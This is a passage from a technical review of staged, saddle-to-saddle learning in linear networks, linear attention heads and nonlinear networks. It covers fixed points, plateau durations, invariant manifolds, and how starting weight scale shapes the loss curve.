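In the merged version, the key-query matrix Uᵢ changes at the rate vᵢE, so a head with a nonzero value weight keeps changing until the error E is zero in every direction. With separate matrices, the key vector changes at the rate vᵢEqᵢ, which is zero when E is zero along qᵢ, even if errors remain in other directions. Once a head's key and query lie within the directions the layer has learned, those remaining errors no longer affect the head, so training can stall with the task partly learned.

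Zhang and colleagues prove that such a fixed point exists for every subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. At each one, the layer has finished learning the directions in the subset and has learned none of the others. The heads in use have keys and queries only within the learned directions. Each unused head has a value weight of zero and either its key or its query within the learned directions. There are 2^D subsets, and if the eigenvalues are distinct, every fixed point computes the same function as one of these. The merged version has only two fixed points, one with no directions learned and one with all of them learned.

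Training from small weights passes near only D + 1 of these points. On the first plateau, E is close to Λ². If vᵢ is positive, the part of kᵢ + qᵢ along eigenvector d grows at the rate vᵢλ_d²/τ, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. If vᵢ is negative, the key and query grow in opposite directions, which has the same effect on the product. Learning this direction removes it from E, so in the heads that are still small, the direction with the next largest eigenvalue now grows fastest. The layer therefore learns the directions one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, just as a two-layer network with white inputs learns its modes from strongest to weakest.

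### One head at a time

To turn this into a formula, Zhang and colleagues use an ansatz, which is a form assumed for the solution in advance. They assume that only one head grows in each stage, and that its key and query both equal v times the next eigenvector. The equal sizes follow from two conserved quantities, |k|² − |q|² and |k|² − v². Gradient flow keeps both constant for any loss, and both are almost zero when the weights start small. The ansatz reduces all the equations to one:

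τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³ · (1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ)/N) · v⁵.

The first term makes the head grow until the second term stops it. In long contexts, growth stops when v³ = 1/λ, so the head contributes the factor 1/λ that least squares requires in that direction.

There are proofs of the gradient equations, the fixed points, the loss at each fixed point and the conserved quantities. An approximation that holds while heads are small implies that those heads align with the next eigenvector. But there is no proof that training moves from each fixed point to the next with exactly one head growing. Zhang and colleagues base this claim on the approximation and on simulations. They trained the four-head layer from six random starts, with D = 4 and N = 31. The loss levelled off at the predicted values every time, and in the run they examined in detail, the value weights closely followed the scalar equation.

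The sequence also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed the same kind of layer under a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that makes all the nonzero singular values of each weight update equal. With this optimizer, all the heads grew together and training avoided the saddles.

### How long each plateau lasts

While v is small, only the growth term matters, and the earlier formula for escaping a saddle holds with L = 3 and s = λ². The wait is

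t ≈ τ / (λ²v₀),

where v₀ is the size of the head at the start of the plateau. The formula carries over because each head is a three-layer linear network with the cubic features z as its input. The first layer uses k to turn z into (βᵀk)x_q, the second takes the dot product with q, and the third multiplies by v. The eigenvalue is squared because the inputs enter twice, once through β and once through the query.

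The simulations used inputs with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The theory gives these losses and waits:

| Next direction to learn | Loss on the plateau, long contexts | Loss on the plateau, N = 31 | Relative wait from equal starting sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 16 |
| none left | 0 | 0.14 | |

In long contexts, each drop in the loss equals the eigenvalue of the direction learned. The last direction therefore removes a quarter as much error as the first, though it takes sixteen times as long to learn.

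The heads also grow during earlier plateaus. Suppose four heads start at 0.01, each already pointing along its own eigenvector. The loss then drops about 625, 1,111, 2,500 and 10,000τ after training starts, so the second plateau lasts only 486τ. With random initial weights, the size of a head when its plateau begins depends on all the training before it. This explains why the timing of the later drops varied more between random starts.

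The merged version is much less sensitive to the size of the starting weights. For the same inputs, its single plateau lasts about 24τ if each layer starts with norm 0.01, and about 37τ if the norm is 0.001. With separate keys and queries, making the starting weights ten times smaller makes the first plateau ten times longer, from 625τ to 6,250τ.

Plateaus can occur even between directions with equal eigenvalues. When Zhang and colleagues used the eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, some runs still learned directions with equal eigenvalues at separate times because the heads started with different random weights. Other runs skipped some of these plateaus.

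### What the layer computes on a plateau

After m drops, in long contexts, the layer predicts

wᵀ(e₁e₁ᵀ + … + e_m e_mᵀ)x_q,

where w is the hidden rule and the e's are the eigenvectors of Λ. It projects the query onto the m directions of largest variance and applies the hidden rule to the result. This is principal component regression with m components, carried out in context.

Suppose the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, the hidden rule is w = (1, −1, 2, 1) and the query is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The correct answer is 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. On the four plateaus the layer predicts 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and after the last drop it predicts 1.7. The second drop makes this prediction worse, although it lowers the average error.

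On every plateau after the first, the layer already learns in context, adapting to the new rule in each sequence, but only for part of the input. The textbook method finds the principal directions from the examples in the sequence. The attention layer instead stores the principal directions of its training distribution in its weights, so it would keep using them in a sequence whose inputs varied along other directions.

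Both versions end at the same solution, which approximates least squares, so a fully trained layer does not show whether it learned in one step or several.

### Longer keys and queries remove plateaus

Real keys and queries have many entries. With rank R, each head has R pairs of key and query vectors but still only one value weight for this task. Zhang and colleagues trained layers with D = 8, N = 31 and nine heads on inputs whose eigenvalues were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They found clear plateaus only when the number of directions learned so far was a multiple of R:

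| Rank R | Directions learned at each clear plateau |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 0, 4 |
| 8 | 0 |

At the other values, the loss paused briefly or not at all. The first key-query pair in a head has to grow together with the value weight, and all three factors start small. By the time the second pair grows, the value weight is already large, so only the pair's two factors are small, and they grow exponentially. In the example with eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.3, the value weight v is about 1.36 after the head learns the first direction. Starting at 0.01, a second pair in the same head then needs about 38τ to learn the next direction, while a new head would need 1,111τ.

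In transformers, R times the number of heads usually equals D. Under this rule, the loss curve of a linear attention layer with eight heads would have at most eight clear plateaus, however many directions the layer had to learn. One head may therefore learn several directions in quick succession during a smooth stretch of the curve.

### When the tasks share an average rule

If the hidden rules have a nonzero average, the zero blocks grow and the layer can memorize a fixed map from the query to the answer (see the previous section). Memorizing also interferes with in-context learning because the two share weights.

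In the merged version, let cᵢ be the block of head i's value matrix that is no longer zero. The prediction gains new terms, including cᵢᵀΛ̂Uᵢx_q. In long contexts Λ̂ is almost the same for every sequence, so this term is the fixed map. But it shares Uᵢ with the in-context term, so the gradients for memorizing and for learning in context both act on Uᵢ.

If a share p of the training sequences have the same rule, the best fixed map is p times that rule. If the shared rule has typical length, this map removes a fraction p² of the initial loss, or 4 per cent when p is 0.2 and 64 per cent when p is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues tested shared rules only in the version with merged key and query matrices, so they did not test where memorizing would fit into the longer sequence of plateaus.

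### Several stages with merged weights

Separate keys and queries are not the only way to get several stages. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved a single-head layer with merged key-query weights that also learns in stages. Its outputs are vectors, so each hidden rule is a matrix. All the rules share their eigenvectors with the input covariance. If the weights share these eigenvectors too, each principal direction has its own output weight p and key-query weight q, which obey

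τ dp/dt = λ²q(1 − pq/a),  τ dq/dt = λ²p(1 − pq/a),

where a is the final value of pq, close to 1/λ in long contexts.

These are the equations for two weights from the second section, with one copy per direction, so the wait is proportional to ln(1/pq)/λ², where p and q are the initial values. The layer learns the directions in the same order as with separate keys and queries, but much sooner. If every weight starts at 0.01, the layer has half learned the direction with eigenvalue 0.4 after about 32τ, and the one with eigenvalue 0.1 after about 576τ. With three factors, the waits were 625τ and 10,000τ. In Bai and Huang's model, whose layer has only one trained matrix, there was no plateau.

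The solution depends heavily on the shared eigenvectors, which keep the directions from interacting. The separation that Zhang and colleagues had to explain is therefore an assumption of the model. In this setting, simulated weights and losses closely matched the formulas.

Mainali and Teixeira then looked for similar stages in nonlinear transformers, using two measures of a weight matrix. The first, the effective rank, measures how evenly the singular values are spread. It is the exponential of their entropy after they are rescaled to add up to one. Two equal values give 2, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. In the solved model, the effective rank dips when the strongest direction grows and recovers as the others catch up. In attention-only transformers with two to four layers, it also dipped around the time that in-context learning appeared, most clearly in the combined query-key matrices.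 In a one-layer model, which did not learn in context, the effective rank of the combined output-value matrices only rose.

The second measure, subspace distance, is how far the directions a matrix spans are from those it spans at the end of training. In the attention-only models, the directions settled before in-context learning appeared or at about the same time. A transformer trained on modular arithmetic fitted its training data long before it could answer new questions. Its directions settled much later, just as its performance on new questions improved.

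These observations fit with directions being learned before strengths, but they are correlations. The subspace distance is measured against the final weights, so it has to reach zero by the end of training, and only the timing of its fall is informative. A dip in effective rank shows that a few singular values have grown ahead of the rest, which could happen for reasons other than those in the solved model.

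### Tasks with shared structure

The stages can also come from the hidden rules instead of the inputs. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a layer with one full-rank head, separate key and query matrices, and white inputs. The hidden rules come from two pools, each confined to its own subspace, and the two subspaces share some directions. Rules from both pools use the shared directions, so the hidden rules vary twice as much along these as along directions in only one subspace.

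Let gᵢ be the strength of the keys and queries along direction i, and let σᵢ be the variance of the hidden rules along it. In long contexts,

τ dgᵢ/dt = σᵢ · v · gᵢ · (1 − v·gᵢ²),

where v is the value weight for the whole head. If the keys and queries start with strength α, the shared directions take a time proportional to 1/α to emerge. The remaining directions have hardly grown by then. To a good approximation, their strength is the square root of α times that of the shared directions, so with α = 0.0001 it has reached only about 0.01 when the shared strength is near 1. But v is now large, and they need only a further time of order ln(1/α). This is the same effect that removes plateaus within a rank-R head.

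The paper compares two overlapping pools with a single pool that covers the same directions equally and has the same total variance. The overlapping pools shorten the long growth phase by up to 17 per cent, with the largest gain at roughly one shared direction for every ten unshared ones. With four shared and eight unshared directions, as in one of the experiments, the formula gives a gain of about 12 per cent. These figures rely on an assumed relation between the two strengths, which agrees with simulations.

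In Kwon and colleagues' long-context equations, learning speeds up because some directions carry more variance than others. They attribute the gain to task diversity, but the hidden rules affect these equations only through their covariance, so a single pool of rules with the same unequal variances would train equally fast.

They found a similar order in a six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture. They trained it on a mixture of ordinary linear regression and a restricted version in which the rule used only five of the ten input entries. The loss fell first on the restricted version and shortly afterwards on ordinary regression.

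The same study tested rules from outside both pools. In long contexts, a trained linear attention layer handled any sum of rules from the two pools, even though training included no such sums. This follows almost directly from the layer's formula, because β and the prediction are both proportional to the hidden rule, so a layer that is right for two rules is also right for their sum. The GPT-2 model behaved the same way, which is more informative because it has no such guarantee. Neither model could handle the parts of a rule outside the span of the training rules, however many examples it received.

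### Learning during training and learning within a context

"Learning" refers to two processes here. Training, where the plateaus occur, changes the weights over many sequences. A trained model also learns within each sequence, improving its estimate of the hidden rule as it reads more examples. Plateaus during training do not imply that this estimate also improves in stages.

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared how two networks learn regression rules. A two-layer linear network learned one fixed rule by gradient descent. A recurrent network was trained on sequences that each had a new rule, so it learned to infer the rule from the examples in its input. Rabinowitz then fixed the recurrent network's weights and measured how well it had captured each singular mode of the current rule after each example.

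The ordinary network took about nine times as long to learn a mode fifty times weaker. The trained recurrent network took only 1.05 times as long, and learned nearly all the modes together. The same recurrent network learned modes one after another when it trained on a single fixed rule, so its architecture doesn't explain the difference. Statistically optimal inference from the examples also learns all the modes together.

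The recurrent network did acquire this ability in stages during training, but in the opposite order. Early on, it estimated the weaker modes of a new rule better than the stronger ones. This doesn't contradict the order found by Zhang and colleagues, which concerns input directions with large variance in every sequence. In Rabinowitz's task, the inputs were white and each rule had its own randomly oriented modes, so no direction stood out across training.

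The two processes are also separate in linear attention. Suppose the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a layer trained on long contexts stops at the plateau after its first drop. Given M examples of a new rule, its average squared error is 0.6 + 1.4/M. The 1.4/M term comes from the direction the layer has learned and shrinks with more examples. The 0.6 comes from the three directions it has not learned, and only further training can reduce it. In a fully trained layer, the error in every direction shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

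## Do attention layers and linear networks learn in stages for the same reason?

Attention layers and linear networks have saddle points for the same reason, but training moves them from one saddle to the next for different reasons. In a linear network, the data make some directions grow faster than others. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, the head that starts out largest outgrows the rest, even if the data make all directions grow equally fast. This account comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on saddle-to-saddle dynamics, which uses the same equations for neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads.

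### Layers as sums of units

Many kinds of layer compute a sum

Σᵢ φ(z; uᵢ) vᵢ,

in which each term belongs to one unit. Here z is the layer's input, uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights of unit i, and φ is the unit's response. Other layers may come before and after. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a hidden neuron, with incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a kernel, a small set of weights that the layer applies at every position of an image or sequence. In an attention layer, a unit is a head, with its key and query weights in uᵢ and its value weights in vᵢ. Softmax attention also fits, because φ may contain the softmax.

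### Fixed points of narrow networks

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron is at a fixed point, where its gradient is zero, and the neuron's outgoing weight is 2. We can build a network with two neurons by giving both the old incoming weights and splitting the outgoing weight into 1.5 and 0.5. The output is the same for every input, so the errors are too. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the average of the error times the neuron's response, which is still zero. The gradients for the two sets of incoming weights are 0.75 and 0.25 times the original, so they are also zero. The wider network is therefore at a fixed point too. Any other split that adds up to 2 also works, such as 3 and −1, so one fixed point of the narrow network becomes a line of them in the wider one.

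We can also add a silent unit if the response φ is zero for some choice of uᵢ (usually uᵢ = 0). A new unit with these weights and vᵢ = 0 leaves the output unchanged, and its gradients vanish for the same reason as those of the two-weight network at (0, 0).

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, discovered both constructions for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and asked whether training can get stuck at the resulting points. Points with a silent neuron are always saddles. If the narrow network is at a minimum, whether the line of split weights contains local minima depends on a matrix computed from the narrow network's errors and the curvature of its activation function. When this matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the whole line consists of saddles. When all its eigenvalues have the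 same sign, part of the line consists of local minima. If they are all positive, for example, the minima are the splits in which both shares have the same sign, such as 1.5 and 0.5.

This suggested another way for a plateau to arise. Training on one example at a time is noisy, so weights that have settled on the segment of minima may move randomly along it until they reach the part made of saddles, where they can escape. The loss stays flat throughout, and nothing has to be growing.

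Zhang and colleagues extended the constructions to kernels and heads, and added two that work only for certain responses φ. If φ grows in proportion to uᵢ, as it does for a ReLU, the new unit can be a rescaled copy of an old one. If φ is linear in uᵢ, the new unit can be a combination of several old ones. These additions matter because the saddles that training visited in their simulations all had silent, rescaled or combined units, and none depended on the exact copies that work for every network.

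Repeating the construction unit by unit and layer by layer shows that every fixed point of a small deep network, including its best possible fit, reappears in every wider network of the same design. In a deep linear network that can still reach a lower loss, such a point must be a saddle, by Kawaguchi's theorem. In other networks it is a saddle under mild conditions, but Fukumizu and Amari showed that it can also be a local minimum.

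### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training, and the network can never use its full width. The set of weights where two neurons are identical is an example of an invariant manifold, and others exist when the response has special properties. In the table, θ stands for all the weights of a unit, both u and v.

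| Response φ | Relation that gradient flow preserves | Equivalent narrower network |
|---|---|---|
| any function | two equal units | keep one and double its v |
| zero for some u | a unit with that u and v = 0 | remove the unit |
| proportional to the size of u | two proportional units, θ₂ = γθ₁ | keep unit 1 and multiply its v by 1 + γ² |
| linear in u | any linearly dependent units | remove one and adjust the v of the others |

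For a ReLU, the factor γ cannot be negative. Suppose one ReLU neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 1, and another has incoming weights (0.5, 1) and outgoing weight 0.5. The second always contributes a quarter as much as the first, so a single neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 1.25 could replace both.

Each independent relation lowers the effective width by one. The manifolds also provide routes between saddles. If a small change to the weights at a saddle with effective width h breaks exactly one relation, the effective width becomes h + 1, and gradient flow cannot increase it further. Training therefore moves towards a fixed point of a network with h + 1 units, which is usually another saddle if the task needs more than h + 1 units.

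Effective width defines simplicity for each architecture. A simple function has low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network and few heads in an attention layer. Zhang and colleagues trained six two-layer networks on tasks that required two units. Four were fully connected or convolutional networks with linear or ReLU units, one had neurons that squared their input, and one was a linear attention layer. Each network had 10 or 50 units, but its learning paused midway at a function that a single unit could compute.

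The definition also explains the attention results in the previous two sections. One merged head can do the whole regression task, so there is no intermediate saddle. A head of rank R can handle R directions, so clear plateaus came after every R directions. But effective widths are only comparable within one architecture. A linear network needs eight neurons to implement a rank-eight map, whereas one merged head can apply a rank-eight matrix to the query.

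### How directions separate in a linear network

Small random weights break every relation slightly, rather than breaking exactly one. Training can still follow an invariant manifold, but only if some part of the weights grows much faster than the rest.

In a two-layer linear network, the singular values provide this difference. If the weights start at size ε, the strongest direction reaches size one after the escape time given earlier, ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then the next direction has only reached about

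ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

For ε = 0.001, this is 0.03 when the second singular value is half the first, and 0.5 when it is nine tenths of the first. The weights are close to rank one when the loss drops in the first case, but not in the second, where the two stages overlap. To reach 0.03 at a ratio of nine tenths, the weights would have to start at 10⁻¹⁵.

The weights of all the neurons turn towards the same pair of input and output directions. They become nearly proportional to one another, so the network behaves as if it had only one neuron.

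### How heads separate in linear attention

The neurons of a linear network all grow at the same rate near zero, so none of them overtakes the others. Heads with separate keys and queries behave differently because a larger head also grows at a faster relative rate. The simplest equation with this property is dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

Compare two units that start at 0.010 and 0.009 under this equation and under dv/dt = v, which describes growth along a single direction in a linear network:

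| Size of the larger unit | Smaller unit if dv/dt = v | Smaller unit if dv/dt = v² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.083 |

The larger unit stays 11 per cent larger than the other under dv/dt = v, but ends up twelve times as large under dv/dt = v². If both units start ten times smaller, the final ratio rises to about 112 under dv/dt = v² and does not change under dv/dt = v.

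A real head has many key and query weights, but Zhang and colleagues used a conserved quantity to reduce its early growth to a single equation. The solution becomes infinite at a time that depends on the head's starting weights. These times and the gaps between them are of order 1/ε, so when the fastest head reaches size one, the others are still of order ε. The derivation assumes that heads can grow whether their value weight starts positive or negative, which is true of linear attention.

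The same equations show that directions also separate within each head. If the data make two directions grow at relative rates s₁ and s₂, the weaker one has reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the stronger one reaches size one, just as in a linear network. In linear attention the rates are proportional to λ², so eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.3 give a ratio of 0.56. With ε = 0.001, the winning head then has a component of about 0.05 along the weaker direction. The data therefore largely determine which direction comes next, and the starting weights determine which head learns it. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the heads still grow one at a time, which explains the plateaus between directions with equal eigenvalues in the previous section.

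The two mechanisms produce different patterns in the weights. At the middle plateau of a linear network, the one learned mode is spread over all the neurons, so the weight matrix has low rank but most neurons are in use. A linear attention layer at the same stage has one large head, and the rest are close to zero. Removing the small heads would hardly change the layer's output, whereas removing a neuron from the linear network would weaken the learned mode. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect networks with the sparse pattern to be easier to prune.

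### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorems on fixed points and invariant manifolds hold for any training set, any depth and a wide class of losses, and they cover softmax attention. The formula ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) is proved for simplified equations that are accurate only near the origin. The result for attention heads rests on a scaling argument about similarly simplified equations.

The argument that extends one escape to a whole sequence of saddles is heuristic. It assumes that weights near an invariant manifold follow it to the next saddle before they drift away, and how near they must be is an open question. The proofs described earlier that establish a full sequence, including the one by Martin and colleagues, cover only diagonal networks and two-layer linear networks with white inputs and special starting weights.

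Knowing the effective width is also not enough to predict which saddle comes next. In a linear network with ten modes, for example, training could stall at any of 45 different rank-two functions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. In the earlier example of coordinates A, B and C, the gradients at the current saddle were not enough to determine the next one.

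It is also not known whether the list of fixed points is complete. For two-layer linear networks, Baldi and Hornik's classification implies that the network at any fixed point computes something a narrower network could compute, unless it is already the best fit. If this held more generally, a network on a plateau at a fixed point short of the solution would be acting as a smaller network, which would help diagnose what a model has learned so far. But a particular dataset could create extra fixed points that do not follow from the architecture.

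One of two conjectures about networks beyond these cases is that units separate at least as clearly when the response depends on a higher power of the weights, since under dv/dt = vᵖ the largest unit outgrows the others even more when p is above 2. A simulation with cubic neurons agreed with this.

The other conjecture is that each layer in a deep network behaves according to how its units depend on their own weights. This would explain why a linear attention layer differs from a three-layer linear network, although both multiply three trained factors. In attention, all three factors belong to one head, whereas in the linear network, the neurons of the second hidden layer share the first weight matrix, and each neuron's response is linear in its own incoming weights. The conjecture therefore predicts separation between directions there, and simulations of three-layer networks showed the expected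 low-rank weights.

However, starting values can matter in deep linear networks too. Near zero, a single mode of a three-layer network obeys da/dt = s·a², the same equation as for the two units above. If two modes have equal singular values and start decoupled at 0.010 and 0.009, the network learns them at clearly different times because of the initialization, not the data.

Deep networks can also start using more layers as they learn. Zhang and colleagues simulated four-layer linear networks with a skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers unchanged. The skipped layers' weights could stay near zero while the other layers learned. A network that skipped two layers trained much like a two-layer network and learned fastest. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and fully connected layer, so their learning stages might involve new layers as well as new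 heads or neurons.

### Why tanh networks break the pattern

A tanh network with small weights starts out almost linear, and its neurons align until their weights are nearly proportional. In a linear network, such neurons act as a single neuron, but tanh neurons with large weights do not. Doubling the input of a tanh neuron from 0.01 to 0.02 almost exactly doubles its output, while doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. Two proportional neurons of different sizes therefore compute functions of different shapes, and no single neuron can replace them. Rank-one weights are no longer on an invariant manifold, so nothing guides training towards the saddle with one effective neuron.

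In simulations, the weights of a tanh network became rank one before the first drop in the loss, but Zhang and colleagues could not predict what happened after that. They think tanh networks probably do not follow saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Tanh networks could still learn in stages on particular tasks, such as the tree-structured data on which Saxe and colleagues' tanh network roughly followed the linear formula.

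The activation function z·tanh(z) is also nonlinear, but it behaves like z² near zero, so one neuron outgrows the others. The small neurons then output almost nothing, and a neuron whose output is zero stays that way under any activation function that is zero at zero. A network with this activation did move from saddle to saddle, with one large neuron at the middle plateau and two at the end.

The first escape of a deep tanh network is better understood. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studied smooth activation functions, including tanh and two that are common in transformers, GeLU and SiLU. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers. With a smooth activation function σ, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh, this expression is about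 −⅔z³ when z is small, so the conservation law holds almost exactly until the network escapes.

Using this, they proved that the waiting time depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth. If the first r layers start at size ε and the others at ordinary size, and r is 2 or more, the wait depends on ε in the same way as in deep linear networks, with r in place of L. A ten-layer network in which only the first two layers start small therefore has a logarithmic wait. In simulations with r from 1 to 6, they fitted one constant for each r at a single value of ε, and the formula closely predicted the escape times at other values of ε.

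The theory covers networks with one output and requires the target to be correlated with the input, which excludes tasks like XOR. If the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, they all begin to grow together during the first escape, in fixed proportions, rather than one at a time. This happens because the network near the saddle responds only to the linear part of the target, which points in a single direction that mixes all the features. The theory does not cover how the network separates them later.

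### Low rank in deep ReLU networks

The fully connected layers of the original transformer used ReLUs. Proportional neurons in a ReLU network stay proportional during training, so the network can follow some of the manifolds that a tanh network cannot. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish two MNIST digits. The two largest singular values of its first weight matrix grew at the two drops in the loss, and the third stayed close to zero.

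With more layers, the first escape is harder to analyse. When all the weights are small, multiplying them by a common factor does not change which way they move, so their direction can settle while they are still tiny. They then grow along that direction, called the escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues proved that along the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers tend towards low rank and their ReLUs have almost no effect. Only a limited number of layers can be high-rank if the escape is fast, and once the activity in one layer is close to rank one, it stays so in all later layers.

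The factor of ℓ^(1/4) given earlier for this result describes how the bound improves with depth, but it leaves out a constant. In full, the share of a layer's squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

8c/(√ℓ − c),

where c depends on the data and the escape speed. If the escape is half as fast as the sizes of the inputs and the initial error could allow, c is about 2.4, and the bound says nothing until about layer 450. It therefore does not guarantee a factor of two by layer 16.

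Experiments show the effect at much smaller depths. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST from small weights. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second appeared towards the end of training.

The early layers can be exceptions even in theory. One example is a ReLU network with three weight matrices, trained on eight equally spaced points on a circle with targets that alternate between 1 and −1. If every matrix must have rank one, the highest escape speed is 0.414. If the first matrix can have rank two, the network can reach a speed of 0.5 by using four neurons that respond to the positive and negative parts of each coordinate. Gradient descent found this faster route more often in wider networks, probably because some group of neurons was more likely to start near it.

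For this reason, Bantzis and colleagues propose another measure of simplicity for deep ReLU networks, the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values through which a function can be computed. They conjecture that bottleneck rank rises from one saddle to the next, as ordinary rank does in linear networks, but they have proved results only for the escape from the first saddle. In their experiments, a six-layer network had more distinct plateaus than a four-layer one, so ReLU networks may need depth as well as small starting weights to learn in clear stages.

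## What makes the plateaus longer, shorter or absent?

Most of the results so far assume that the starting weights are small, that the modes differ in strength and that training follows the gradient. Changing any of these conditions can shorten or remove the plateaus. Linear networks and linear attention sometimes respond differently to the same change. These differences can be used to test the previous section's explanation that plateaus come from the data in linear networks and from the starting weights in linear attention.

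### Rich and lazy training

In the earlier example with singular values 4, 2 and 1, each mode started at a strength of 0.0001, and the network half learned them after 1.3, 2.5 and 4.6τ. If they all start at 0.25, the same formula gives 0.34, 0.49 and 0.55τ, and the three drops merge into one smooth drop. Training from small weights is called the rich regime because the hidden units' features change greatly. In the lazy regime, which usually comes from large weights, the features barely change.

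The relative size of the layers matters as well as their overall size. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer network with white inputs for starting weights that satisfy

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = c·I,

where I is the identity matrix and c measures how much larger the second layer is than the first. Gradient flow keeps c constant. Fukumizu's 1998 solution covers c = 0, where the layers are balanced. They also showed that a standard way of drawing random weights comes close to satisfying the condition when the network is wide.

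For a single mode, the condition says that b² − a² = c. The sum a² + b², which sets the speed of learning, is then √(c² + 4u²), so the strength u obeys

du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) · (s − u)/τ.

With c = 0 this is the logistic equation again, and growth is slow while u is small. When c is much larger than s, the square root hardly changes, and u approaches s as 1 − e^(−|c|t/τ). Every mode then learns at the same rate, whatever its singular value. Solving the equation from a starting strength close to zero gives these half-learning times, in units of τ:

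| c | Singular value 4 | Singular value 2 | Singular value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

In the last row, the smaller layer does nearly all the learning. Its weight for the mode with s = 1 grows from almost nothing to 0.31, while the larger layer's weight goes from 3.16 to 3.18. Dominé and colleagues found the same division when they trained networks on a hierarchy of living things. The smaller layer learned the structure of the hierarchy, while the larger one kept a structure unrelated to the task. When both layers started from large random weights, neither showed the hierarchy.

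An imbalance can also delay part of the learning. Suppose a network has more inputs than outputs, and its hidden layer is only as wide as its output. If the first layer's weights are much larger than the second's, the hidden units respond to a nearly fixed set of input directions, which may not include the ones the task needs. The network first fits what it can with these features, and the features change direction only later. The larger the imbalance, the longer this delay. If the second layer's weights are larger instead, the first layer can learn everything the task needs without this delay.

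The same equation explains why training can stall when a task is reversed. If the two-weight network has learned s = 1 with a = b = 1 and the target changes to −1, both weights shrink together and converge to the saddle at zero. In simulations of larger balanced networks, rounding errors eventually let training escape, but only after a very long time. With c = 0.01, the strength still changes at a rate of 0.01/τ as it passes zero, and it falls from 0.5 to −0.5 in about 5τ.

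Larger starting weights also smooth out the stages in linear attention. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues varied the starting scale from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 for merged key-query weights, and from 0.02 to 0.8 for separate rank-one keys and queries. Increasing the scale shortened the single plateau of the merged version and every plateau of the separate version. At the largest scales, both losses fell along a smooth, roughly exponential curve. At intermediate scales, the curves combined this shape with softened steps. Zhang and colleagues note that the starting weights used in practice often lie in this middle range, and that such mixed curves are common, including in language models as they form induction heads.

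### Large starting weights that still give stages

Learning can proceed in stages even when the starting weights are large. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, because the network started far from the saddle at zero. It then levelled off, and the remaining drops had the usual sigmoid shape. They believe nobody had observed this pattern before.

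If the starting weights are a rank-one matrix plus a small perturbation, they lie close to the invariant manifold of effective width one, and the network quickly reaches the best fit available to a single neuron. For singular values of 4, 2 and 1, this is the saddle with a loss of 2.5. The loss can't fall further until the perturbation grows along the second mode, as in a network that starts with small weights. The departure from low rank therefore still has to start small, though the weights as a whole need not.

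When the starting rank was exactly what the task needed, the whole loss curve was one rapid exponential drop. The network still ended with the low-rank, task-shaped weights that rich training finds, even though an exponential loss curve is often taken as a sign of lazy training. Similarly, in Dominé and colleagues' solution, a network with c = 0 ends with task-specific features whatever its overall starting scale.

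Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the strength of feature learning depends on how far the starting weights are from the invariant manifolds of low effective width. Ordinary large random weights are far from all of these manifolds. In their simulations with such weights, increasing their scale gradually shortened the plateaus, and training passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, even though the plateaus were hard to see.

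### Equal modes and extra units

To separate the effect of the data from that of the starting weights, Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds of model three modes. The modes' strengths were proportional to n^(−κ), for n = 1, 2 and 3, and rescaled to add up to one. The strengths are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 when κ = 1, and all 1/3 when κ = 0.

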